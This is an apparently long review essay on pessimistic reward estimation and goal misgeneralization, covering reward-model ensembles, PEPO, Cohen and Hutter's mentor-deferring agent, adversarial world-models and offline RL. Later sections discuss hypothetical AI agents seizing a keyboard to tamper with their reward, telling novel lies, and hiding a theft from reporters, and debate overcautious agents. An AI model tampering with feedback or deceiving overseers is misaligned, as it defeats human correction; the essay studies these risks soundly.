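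Hahami and colleagues show that the other ensemble rules are special cases of the KL rule. The KL rule becomes the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$. If they don't, this variance formula can be too pessimistic. In an example with ten models and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives −2.96, which is lower than any model's score, while the KL rule gives −1.20. An ensemble of five also estimates the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71%.

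Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule by flipping the signs, so that uncertainty raises the score. With $\beta = 1$, the strange answer then gets 3.78. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either rule. The argument for pessimism is that optimization favors answers the reward model overrates. Experiments are needed to show whether lowering uncertain scores helps in practice, and their paper reports none.

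### From better scores to fewer bad runs

Early results for ensembles were encouraging. Coste and colleagues used five reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on comparisons with a quarter of the labels wrong. In best-of-N selection, either pessimistic rule improved the final gold score by about 75% over a single reward model, with no overoptimization even at 12,500 answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

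Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, asked how often training makes a model worse than it was before. They first trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. The ten gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Their method multiplies the KL penalty by the variance of the scores, so that training maximizes

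$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In the example with ten scores, doubling the probability of the strange answer would result in a penalty of 4.0 each time the model gave that answer, compared with 0.03 for the familiar answer.

For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with the ordinary penalty. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of reward models, 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5% of those trained with this method. In the other combinations, which used Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the reduction ranged from 5 to 29 percentage points. Pessimism made bad runs less common in all seven combinations, but it did not significantly change the average reward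 in any of them.

The six combinations without GPT-2 were a favourable test. A large language model gave each answer a range of scores. Training used random scores from that range, and the researchers defined the true reward as its midpoint, so the errors averaged out to zero. The theory behind the method makes a similar assumption. These results support pessimism as a protection against noise, but they can't show whether it protects against a bias that pushes every score the same way. The GPT-2 test was more realistic because a separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward.

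### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Training many reward models takes a lot of compute. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty using only one. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. This network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its squared error serves as $\alpha$ in the lower confidence bound.

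They used Llama-3.2-3B to write up to 512 answers per question and trained the second network only on Llama's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested the method on new GSM8K questions and on two harder sets, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$, in per cent.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
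|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced overoptimization on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. But on both harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. Much of the benefit there came from avoiding odd answers, which helps only when ordinary answers are right more often than odd ones.

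Two GSM8K questions show how the penalty changed the ranking of answers. In one, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but a long answer mistakenly gave him half of David's much smaller load. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In the other, about rodents in a pet shop, a short correct answer rose from 976th to first. The wrong laundry answer also ignored the required format, so its format, rather than its faulty reasoning, may have caused the drop.

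A larger second network predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues explain that it also predicted the activity on unusual answers too well, so $\alpha$ no longer distinguished them from ordinary ones.

### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the human comparisons directly. It relies on the fact that the best policy under the KL-penalized objective determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

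$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}(x)$$

DPO adjusts the policy until the rewards implied by the policy predict which answers people preferred. These rewards can be wrong in the same ways as those from an explicit reward model.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) adds pessimism with a method called PEPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a policy on each, using small sets of added weights to save resources. It then gives an answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns it, after a correction for each policy's baseline. For example, suppose three policies give a familiar answer probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, and a strange one 0.70, 0.60 and 0.02. The strange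 answer has the higher average, but PEPO, leaving the correction aside, makes the familiar answer ten times as likely.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose typical answers are well represented in the data. The guarantee for ordinary DPO requires the data to cover the answers of every possible policy, including bad ones. If $\pi^*$ is the policy used for comparison and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the source of the answers that people judged, the coverage PEPO needs is measured by

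$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

PEPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ or faster, where $N$ is now the number of comparisons. The proof covers only problems small enough to list every prompt and answer in a table. The bound also grows with the number of possible answers, so it is a weak guarantee for a real language model.

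In experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, Barla and colleagues measured how often a trained model's answers beat the original model's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where another language model judges the answers. With DPO, the win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, it rose and levelled off if there were enough policies. PEPO's best win rate was 76% when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% when training Mistral-7B. The better of two rival methods for limiting overoptimization reached 71% and 83%.

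Using more policies didn't always help, because each one then trained on less data. Training on separate data makes the policies' random errors more independent, but it can't remove a bias shared by the whole dataset. For example, if the people who made the comparisons consistently preferred confident answers, every policy would learn to prefer them too.

### When every model makes the same mistake

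An ensemble can reveal a mistake only if its members disagree about it. Suppose all ten reward models in the earlier example had given the strange answer a score of 4. The variance would be 0, and the mean, the minimum and the KL worst case would all be 4 for any $\beta$, so more pessimism would not lower the score.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found mistakes shared across the reward models in an ensemble. They built ensembles of five reward models from versions of the T5 language model. In some ensembles, the members differed only in the random seed for training on human preferences. In others, each member came from a separately pretrained T5, which made the errors more diverse. They tested best-of-N selection on a summarization task, with a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries chosen by the more diverse ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3%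 for the less diverse ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But even the more diverse ensemble rewarded some undesirable behavior. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, although only 8% of the preferred answers in the training data did. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The individual reward models also rewarded this behavior, so averaging their scores could not remove it.

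Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward model ensembles tend to report uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can push answers into regions where every reward model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong way.

The corridor raises the same difficulty, since ten reward models trained on its recordings may all learn to score the wall highly. Different seeds might still make the models disagree, as happened with Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, and the engineers could then at least see that the evidence is ambiguous. But they can't rely on the models to disagree, and agreement is not evidence that the models have learned the intended reward.

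A penalty for unfamiliar answers can catch some shared mistakes, because it doesn't depend on disagreement. It would miss a mistake about familiar answers, such as a preference for a confident tone that is common in the training data.

### Do the experiments test goals?

These experiments measure the quality of answers. Most rely on a stronger judge, either a larger reward model or another language model. Yu and colleagues check answers against known solutions, which is more reliable but only works for questions with a definite answer.

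None of the experiments trains a policy on tasks where two goals favor the same behavior and then tests it on tasks where they favor different behavior. Yu and colleagues change the kind of question, but they select among an existing model's answers instead of training a new policy. Eisenstein and colleagues come closest to examining what a policy has learned, since they track habits such as writing lists. But they measure these habits on the same kinds of task as in training, and the reward models rewarded those habits.

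The evidence therefore supports pessimism as a way to get better or more reliable answers from an imperfect reward model. It does not show whether pessimism changes which goal a policy pursues in new situations. Some of Mishra and colleagues' models learned to choose option A when trained on accurate rewards, so a pessimistic correction would have had no error to remove.

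## Can a single worst case cover both dynamics and reward?

In a new building, the corridor robot may be wrong about both the dynamics and the reward. Rigter and colleagues' uncertainty sets pair dynamics with costs, but only for a fixed list of states. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that needs no such list. Each member of its uncertainty set is a complete theory of what the agent will observe, including the rewards.

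### Reward as one more prediction

Cohen and Hutter call these theories world-models. A world-model $\nu$ takes the history $h$ (every action, observation and reward so far) and the next action, and returns a probability for each possible pair of next observation and reward. Its predictions can depend on the whole history, so the agent doesn't need to meet the same situation twice.

The agent starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$ for each world-model. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability the model gave to what actually happened and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Suppose $\nu_{\text{coin}}$ and $\nu_{\text{wall}}$ differ only in that one predicts rewards from $R_{\text{coin}}$ and the other from $R_{\text{wall}}$. Both fit the training corridors equally well, so after any amount of training there

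$$\frac{w(\nu_{\text{coin}} \mid h)}{w(\nu_{\text{wall}} \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu_{\text{coin}})}{w(\nu_{\text{wall}})}$$

Two models can therefore agree on the whole past and still disagree about the reward for something new. An agent that planned with the single most probable model would settle the question by its prior. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead ranks the models by their current weight and adds them to a set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$, starting from the top, until their total weight exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. If four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, then $\beta = 0.85$ keeps two models, with a total of 0.9, and $\beta = 0.95$ keeps three, with a total of 0.98. The agent then applies maximin to the set:

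$$\pi^{\beta} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h)$$

Suppose the robot is in a corridor with the coin far to the left. Values lie between 0 and 1, as Cohen and Hutter scale them.

| Model and weight | Wall only | Coin only | Coin, then wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the wall, sound floor (0.6) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reward for the coin, sound floor (0.3) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
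| Reward for the wall, weak floor on the left (0.08) | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No more reward after taking a coin away from the wall (0.02) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Worst value, $\beta = 0.85$** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.6** |
| **Worst value, $\beta = 0.95$** | **0.1** | **0.05** | **0.05** |

With $\beta = 0.85$, the robot plans to visit both places. With $\beta = 0.95$, the set also contains the model with the weak floor, and the best plan is to go only to the wall. The worst case for that plan comes from a model with a different reward, while the worst case for visiting both places comes from a model with different dynamics, so a single minimum covers both kinds of error.

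A single worst case covers both dynamics and reward only if the relevant model is in the set. If $\nu_{\text{coin}}$ had a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.3, a robot with $\beta = 0.95$ could leave it out and walk to the wall with no sign of a problem. Training in the original corridors could never raise that weight relative to $\nu_{\text{wall}}$, so the robot would need a larger $\beta$ or a prior that gives $\nu_{\text{coin}}$ more weight.

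### When the agent asks its mentor

A worst-case value of 0.1 is poor, and a more pessimistic robot could rate every plan as worthless. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, which is a human or trusted policy that can choose an action for it. The agent learns a distribution over possible mentor policies from the mentor's past choices.

At each step, it draws one mentor policy and one world-model at random, according to their current weights. Let $X$ be the value of following that policy in that model, and let $Y$ be the best worst-case value the agent could achieve by itself. It also draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It defers to the mentor if

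$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0$$

The agent is therefore more likely to defer when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's own cautious plan guarantees. Suppose the robot is certain that its mentor would fetch the coin and then go to the wall. With $\beta = 0.85$, $Y$ is 0.6 and the robot defers at the first step with probability 1.5%. With $\beta = 0.95$, $Y$ falls to 0.1 and the probability rises to 24%.

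Asking the mentor can also change the robot's own plan. If the mentor walks across the left-hand floor and it holds, the model with the weak floor loses all its weight. The other weights rescale to about 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. The top two now add up to more than 0.95, so even the more pessimistic robot prefers the combined trip.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the pessimistic policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. If $\mu$ is the true environment and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy, then with probability 1

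$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\left[V_{\mu}^{\pi^{\beta}}(h_t) - V_{\mu}^{\pi^m}(h_t)\right] \ge 0$$

The probability of deferring also tends to zero. It can rise again when something new happens, but it exceeds any given positive level only finitely often.

In one toy case the agent does better than its mentor. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, at any level of $\beta$.

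The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, perhaps one that nobody has thought to describe. Consider a world-model $\mu_E$ that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu_E$ predicts the past as well as the truth does, so evidence can't reduce its weight relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays in the set, and any plan that starts by causing $E$ has a worst value of 0. The agent then either finds a plan with a positive worst value or defers. Cohen and Hutter show that

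$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight. If that weight is one in a thousand, $\beta = 0.99999$ guarantees a probability of at least 99%. A more complicated event would usually have a smaller prior weight and require a $\beta$ even closer to 1.

The corridor robot has no precedent for taking a coin that isn't at the wall, or for walking to the wall when the coin is elsewhere. If it is sufficiently pessimistic, it will do neither on its own initiative until its mentor has shown it one of them. The theorem doesn't identify the right goal, but this strong caution keeps the robot from acting on a guess.

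Cohen and Hutter criticise robust MDPs for lacking this protection. The robust planners of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui assume approximate knowledge of all the transition probabilities. According to Cohen and Hutter, gaining that knowledge would require observing every failure state the planner is supposed to avoid. This is somewhat too strong for the version of Iyengar's method that builds its sets from data, because few observations produce a wide set, which lets the adversary send the robot to almost any state on the engineers' list. But each of those states still has the reward the engineers gave it, and the worst case can't include a state they didn't list, such as an overlooked lift shaft.

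The theorems also make demanding assumptions. The true environment must be among the agent's world-models, and the performance results also require the mentor's policy to be among its mentor models. The world-models must also include $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, so the guarantee covers only events that a program can recognise within related limits. The guarantee directly covers actions that cause $E$ immediately, but "taking an action that will probably lead to $E$ next year" is a separate event, and recognising it may take more computation than the limits allow.

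The performance result also uses the reward the agent actually receives. If the engineers' equipment rewards the robot for reaching the wall, the robot learns to earn that reward at least as well as its mentor does. The safety theorem holds even if the reward is wrong, but it doesn't protect against anything the mentor has already done.

Finally, the results don't establish how long learning takes, and the calculations are far too large to carry out. To find a nearly optimal policy, Cohen and Hutter's algorithm evaluates every possible future up to some horizon. For an agent with 3 actions, 10 observations, 2 rewards, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps and there are about $10^{39}$ futures.

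### How much pessimism would be enough?

In a February 2020 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to make people confident it was safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to outperform its mentor. A reader of the post pointed out another drawback: such an agent won't take extreme action even in an extreme situation. It could still defer to its mentor in an emergency, if the mentor had time to respond.

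Cohen and Hutter give an informal reason to expect useful behaviour anyway. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ should be able to act on most patterns that are more than 99% likely to be real, given its observations. They tentatively suspect that humans very often fail to notice and exploit patterns this clear.

Avoiding some dangers may also take much less pessimism than the theorem requires. Suppose people in an office judge an agent's work and type in its reward. One world-model predicts reward from how satisfied those people are, while another predicts it from the number entered on the keyboard. The two agree unless someone interferes with the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models can't assign this plan a higher value than the satisfaction model does, which is presumably low. Cohen and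 Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter. The argument has the same structure as the coin and the wall, and it also fails if the benign model has too little weight to enter the set.

### Training inside an adversary's model

Cohen's post also mentioned a possible approximation, in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. He developed the idea in a later essay, *Safety cases for Pessimism*. As the agent acts in the real world, it collects data. A second program, the adversary, learns a world-model from these data and tries to give the agent low rewards, but its model may not fit the data much worse than the best available one. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. In symbols, the aim is

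$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; V_{\nu}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\nu) \le \min_{\nu'} L(\nu') + \kappa$$

where $L$ measures how badly a model fits the data and may include a penalty for complexity. A larger $\kappa$ gives the adversary more freedom and makes the agent more pessimistic.

Cohen's main example is lying. Suppose the training data contain many lies, and each led to a very low reward. The most probable model might predict punishment only for lies that people can recognise. But a model that predicts punishment for every lie also fits the data, and the adversary selects it because it gives the agent less reward. Inside the adversary's model, the agent can then try lies that no human has ever encountered, receive a low reward and learn not to tell them. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with human feedback.

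This argument depends on training data in which lies never earned a high reward. If some lies fooled the supervisors and did, any model that fits the data well has to predict a high reward for those lies. The adversary can still predict punishment for different lies, but the further it generalises that punishment, the more exceptions its model needs. Cohen considers it easy enough to provide data in which lying was always punished. That seems reasonable for questions with known answers, but providing such data seems much harder for tasks that people can't check.

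Cohen also applies pessimism to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it internally knows. In the standard example, cameras guard a diamond and people label the videos according to whether they think it is still there. A network trained on these labels may learn to report whether the diamond is there, or only whether a person watching the video would think so. The two reports differ after a theft that the cameras miss. Cohen proposes training several reporters that fit the labels and raising the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing. This works only if the reporters differ in such a way that at least one has learned to report the truth.

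Cohen makes a more ambitious claim about goal misgeneralization. He argues that nothing is out of distribution for the policy, because it trains in the adversary's model and can try novel actions there. His argument is persuasive for novel actions. If every robot in the recorded data walked right, the policy can still try walking left in the model, and the adversary can give that a low reward.

A novel circumstance is different, because the adversary has to generate it. The policy can't practise in a corridor with the coin in cell 1 unless some simulated trials start that way. The adversary can include a few such trials and still fit the data well. If the coin lay in cell 9 in every recorded trial, a model that puts it elsewhere 1% of the time has an average log loss only about 0.01 higher per trial. But because the adversary seeks low rewards, it could use this 1% for corridors where nobody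 can reach the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed a similar problem with their maximin adversaries, which filled their stores with unsolvable mazes.

Even when the adversary moves the coin within reach, the data don't determine which reward the robot should get. If the policy learns to go to the wall, the adversary can switch to a model that rewards only the coin, then switch back if the policy learns to fetch the coin. This may teach the robot to visit both places or ask for help if those options exist, but otherwise the robot has no safe choice to learn.

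The policy in Cohen's later proposal is also a trained system. The 2020 agent instead calculates its maximin plan from the full current history at every step, so it repeats an earlier behavior only if the new calculation still favors it. A network trained in the adversary's model could learn a proxy that earns full reward in every simulated trial but differs from the intended goal in the real building. The agent keeps collecting real data, which can correct the model and then the policy, but the correction may come too late to prevent a harmful first action.

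The essay reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these problems would occur. The only published reply found in a search was a short comment from a reader, who compared the method to generative adversarial networks and asked how much it would advance AI capabilities relative to safety.

Cohen discusses the danger that the adversary could find a plausible disaster in every action and leave the agent unable to act. To reduce this danger, he suggests that engineers can add data showing that certain actions turned out well, and he cites the earlier proof that a pessimistic agent with a mentor eventually matches the mentor's performance. Engineers can also make harmful models more complex, so that less pessimism is enough. Finally, they can be pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and treat others as ordinary risks, such as whether God hates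 people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

Selective pessimism would probably make the agent much more useful, but it loses part of the original agent's appeal, because someone has to know which questions are dangerous. Cohen adds that an agent too cautious to be useful would be a graceful failure rather than a catastrophe. This is often true of a chatbot that declines to answer, but not of a self-driving lorry that stops on a motorway.

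### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Existing algorithms use a simpler form of joint pessimism. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, as CLARE does. Many offline algorithms assign a low value to behaviour that isn't in the recordings, whether the uncertainty is about its consequences or its reward.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this pessimism can produce good behaviour even from useless or misleading rewards. They replaced the rewards in standard collections of recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents in total.

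One of the tasks uses a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper, which must move forward quickly without falling. The table shows results for the pessimistic algorithm ATAC on a scale where an expert scores about 100. "Imitation" means copying the recorded actions.

| Rewards used in training | Recordings of a random policy | Recordings of a partly trained policy | Recordings of many policies |
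|---|---|---|---|
| (The recordings themselves) | 1.2 | 44.3 | 15.0 |
| None (imitation) | 3.6 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| True | 5.6 | 84.8 | 101.5 |
| True, falls deleted | 18.8 | 88.1 | 99.4 |
| Zero, falls deleted | 22.6 | 94.0 | 65.7 |
| Random, falls deleted | 18.4 | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| Negated, falls deleted | 30.5 | 91.5 | 48.1 |

When agents were trained on recordings of the partly trained policy, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true reward. Agents trained on negated rewards stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

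Li and colleagues removed the hopper's falls from the data with wrong rewards, so that falling counted as unrecorded behaviour. When the data came from a random policy, removing the falls raised the score from 5.6 to 18.8 even with the true reward, which accounts for much of the wrong rewards' apparent advantage. The researchers also tried up to four settings for the algorithm's degree of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score, which engineers who didn't know the true reward couldn't do.

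Li and colleagues explain the effect by a "survival instinct", an incentive to remain in recorded situations over the long term. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the data never include action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi} \le 0$$

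The constraint is that the agent must never leave the data. The proof uses the fact that such algorithms do well under every reward in a set whose members agree with $\tilde r$ on the data and differ elsewhere. Some of these rewards heavily penalise leaving the data, so a policy that does well under all of them has to stay inside. Cohen and Hutter's world-models similarly agree on the past and differ on something new.

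Staying inside the data produces good behaviour only if the data are favourable. Li and colleagues call data positively biased if every policy that approximately solves the constrained problem is also nearly optimal for the true reward. Recordings of the hopper often have this property because a trial ends when the hopper falls, so the longest recordings tend to show the best performance. Imitation doesn't exploit this fully, because an action can appear in the data and still lead to a fall later.

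The effect was weaker or absent without such a bias. Recordings of many different policies showed many ways to stay upright, and agents needed the true reward to choose among them. On a running task called halfcheetah, every trial lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot moves, and most algorithms trained on wrong rewards did no better than imitation. With recordings of a random policy, for example, the algorithm CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward, 1.0 with zero rewards and −5.4 with negated rewards.

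Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks in which a robot arm must reach a goal, such as pushing an object to a target. ATAC and a similar algorithm generally matched or beat imitation despite wrong rewards, even with goals that were not in the data. But the researchers ended successful trials with a signal that the algorithms treat as staying at the goal forever. Without that signal, successful and failed trials would have had the same length, and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

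The same instinct can help enforce safety rules. The researchers deleted every unsafe step from the data for 16 simulated tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised algorithm on each task. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its safety costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

In the corridor, a similar bias could compensate for a wrong reward. Suppose the recordings show people fetching coins from many cells and never going anywhere else. Even if the engineers label these recordings with $R_{\text{wall}}$, a robot that stays within them will fetch the coin. But if every recorded coin lay in cell 9, a trial with the coin in cell 1 starts outside the data. The robot can't move the coin, so it can't return to a recorded situation, and Li and colleagues' theorem no longer applies.

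Their results also complicate the usual advice to collect varied data. Varying the coin's position helped the CoinRun agents, but their reward was correct. When the reward is wrong, varied data can do harm by giving the agent more recorded ways to pursue that reward. If the corridor recordings also included people walking past the coin to the wall, a robot trained on $R_{\text{wall}}$ could do the same while staying within the data.

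## Why can a cautiously estimated reward still produce a policy with the wrong goal?

Engineers can apply a pessimistic reward estimate while the corridor robot is acting or while they are training it. If the robot plans its actions, it can use the estimate in every new building. If it instead runs a trained policy, it has no estimate to use, so pessimism can affect it only through the scores it received in training.

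Suppose the engineers train ten reward models on recordings from the original corridors. All ten give a score of 1 for reaching the wall and taking the coin together. When the coin is in cell 1, seven models reward reaching the wall and three reward taking the coin. The robot can also call an engineer, which every model scores at 0.5.

| Plan when the coin is in cell 1 | Mean of the ten scores | Lowest of the ten scores |
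|---|---|---|
| Go to the wall | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fetch the coin | 0.3 | 0 |
| Call an engineer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot goes to the wall if its planner uses the mean score, but calls an engineer if the planner uses the lowest score. The engineers can switch rules at any time, and the robot will use the new rule for its next decision.

Suppose the same ten models supply the rewards for training a policy in the original corridors. All ten agree there, so the lowest score equals the mean and pessimism changes nothing. The policy learns to walk right, since that earns 1 and calling an engineer earns only 0.5. In the new building it may still walk right, because the robot no longer calculates the ten scores.

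### Lower scores leave the tie in place

The engineers could be more pessimistic by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever they have little evidence. Suppose this lowers the reward for the final step from 1 to 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the starting cell falls from 0.73 to 0.51, both for a robot that seeks the coin and for one that seeks the wall.

The same holds for any other change to the reward. If two policies choose the same actions in every situation that occurs in training, no reward function $\tilde r$ can separate them there:

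$$\pi_1(a \mid s) = \pi_2(a \mid s) \text{ for every training state } s \;\Rightarrow\; V^{\pi_1}_{\tilde r} = V^{\pi_2}_{\tilde r} \text{ for every } \tilde r$$

It doesn't matter whether $\tilde r$ comes from an ensemble's minimum, a confidence bound or a worst case over a set. A changed reward might still affect which goal the network learns first, for instance by slowing learning, but there is no general reason to expect this to favour the coin.

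The engineers could add corridors with the coin in cell 1 and score those with the ten models too. The two goals would then lead to different behaviour, but the lowest score would be 0 for both. The policy could learn to call an engineer if that option is available during training. Pessimism can shape a policy's response to ambiguity, but only if training includes situations where the ambiguity matters.

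Some systems fall between the two designs. Best-of-N selection, for example, uses a reward model to choose among a language model's candidate answers each time it responds, much as a planner would. This helps only if the candidates include a good one. If a trained policy generates the robot's candidate routes and always has it walk right, even a perfect reward model can only choose among routes that end at the wall.

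### A critic and a policy with different goals

Many training algorithms already include a critic, which predicts future reward. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that correcting the critic's predictions would be enough to correct a wrong goal.

They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded the value the critic gave each one. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how strongly each part of an image influenced the critic's output, and found that the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin. The critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level, although the game gave a reward only for the coin.

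They then made the end wall permeable, so that the player could run through it. In a typical trial, the critic's estimate peaked when the player was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. In all 114 cases where the player reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. If the policy had shared the critic's goal, the player would have stayed near the wall or come back. The policy had apparently learned to move right, not to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value.

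The experiment covers one game and one family of training algorithms. The agent never saw the far side of the wall in training, so the critic's lower estimates there may partly reflect unfamiliar images. "Keep moving right" is also close to a fixed habit, which makes it a weaker example of a goal than seeking out a particular place. Still, the result shows that a critic can be a poor predictor of what its policy will do.

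The way such algorithms use a critic helps to explain this. A simple version judges each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by its advantage:

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Training makes actions with a higher advantage more likely. Suppose a critic has learned the correct values for the best route to the wall in the original corridors. From cell 5, a step right has an advantage of 0 and a step left has an advantage of −0.14. The coin is at the wall, so a critic with the correct values for the coin gives the same advantages, and swapping one critic for the other would not change any updates in these corridors.

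With the coin in cell 1, the corrected critic gives a step left an advantage of 0 and a step right an advantage of −0.14, so further training there would push the policy towards the coin. Correcting the critic after training ends doesn't change the policy's behaviour, because the policy acts without the critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

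### Do trained policies have goals?

So far, "the policy's goal" has described how the policy behaves. Researchers disagree about whether the phrase also describes something inside the network, and about how the training reward relates to the goal.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, rather than becoming what the trained policy optimizes. If the robot's network was computing something like "continue to the end of the corridor" shortly before a reward, training makes that computation more likely in similar situations. In this view, the network doesn't need to represent the reward or prefer outcomes with more of it. A more cautious reward estimate would then change which computations training strengthens, and by how much, but would not give the policy a cautious goal.

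*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about Turner's argument, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing when this is so. Reward is most clearly the target for a planner that calculates the reward of each option and picks the highest. Turner's argument is more plausible for a policy that only retains the effects of past rewards.

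Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal" to mean two things. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between the measure of success that drives learning and the state of the world that an agent acts to bring about. After training ends, only the second still affects what the agent does. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, is affected by both at once. Engineers could therefore keep using a pessimistic reward to adjust a robot that learns on the job, though the robot might do some harm before it learned.

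Language models complicate Turner's argument because their pretraining data usually includes text about rewards and training. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reasoning about how to get a high score. Ngo and colleagues describe one possible goal of this kind, maximising the number that a human supervisor records. They note that tampering with the feedback mechanism can earn a high reward whatever the reward function is. Making the function more pessimistic would not remove that incentive, because an agent that controls the recorded number can bypass the function.

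Ngo and colleagues require more than consistent behaviour for a policy to have a goal. By their definition, a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the policy favours. A planner's reward model can contain such a goal if it has learned a reliable representation of desirable outcomes. They say it is unclear which representations the learned models contain, even in the planning agent PlaNet.

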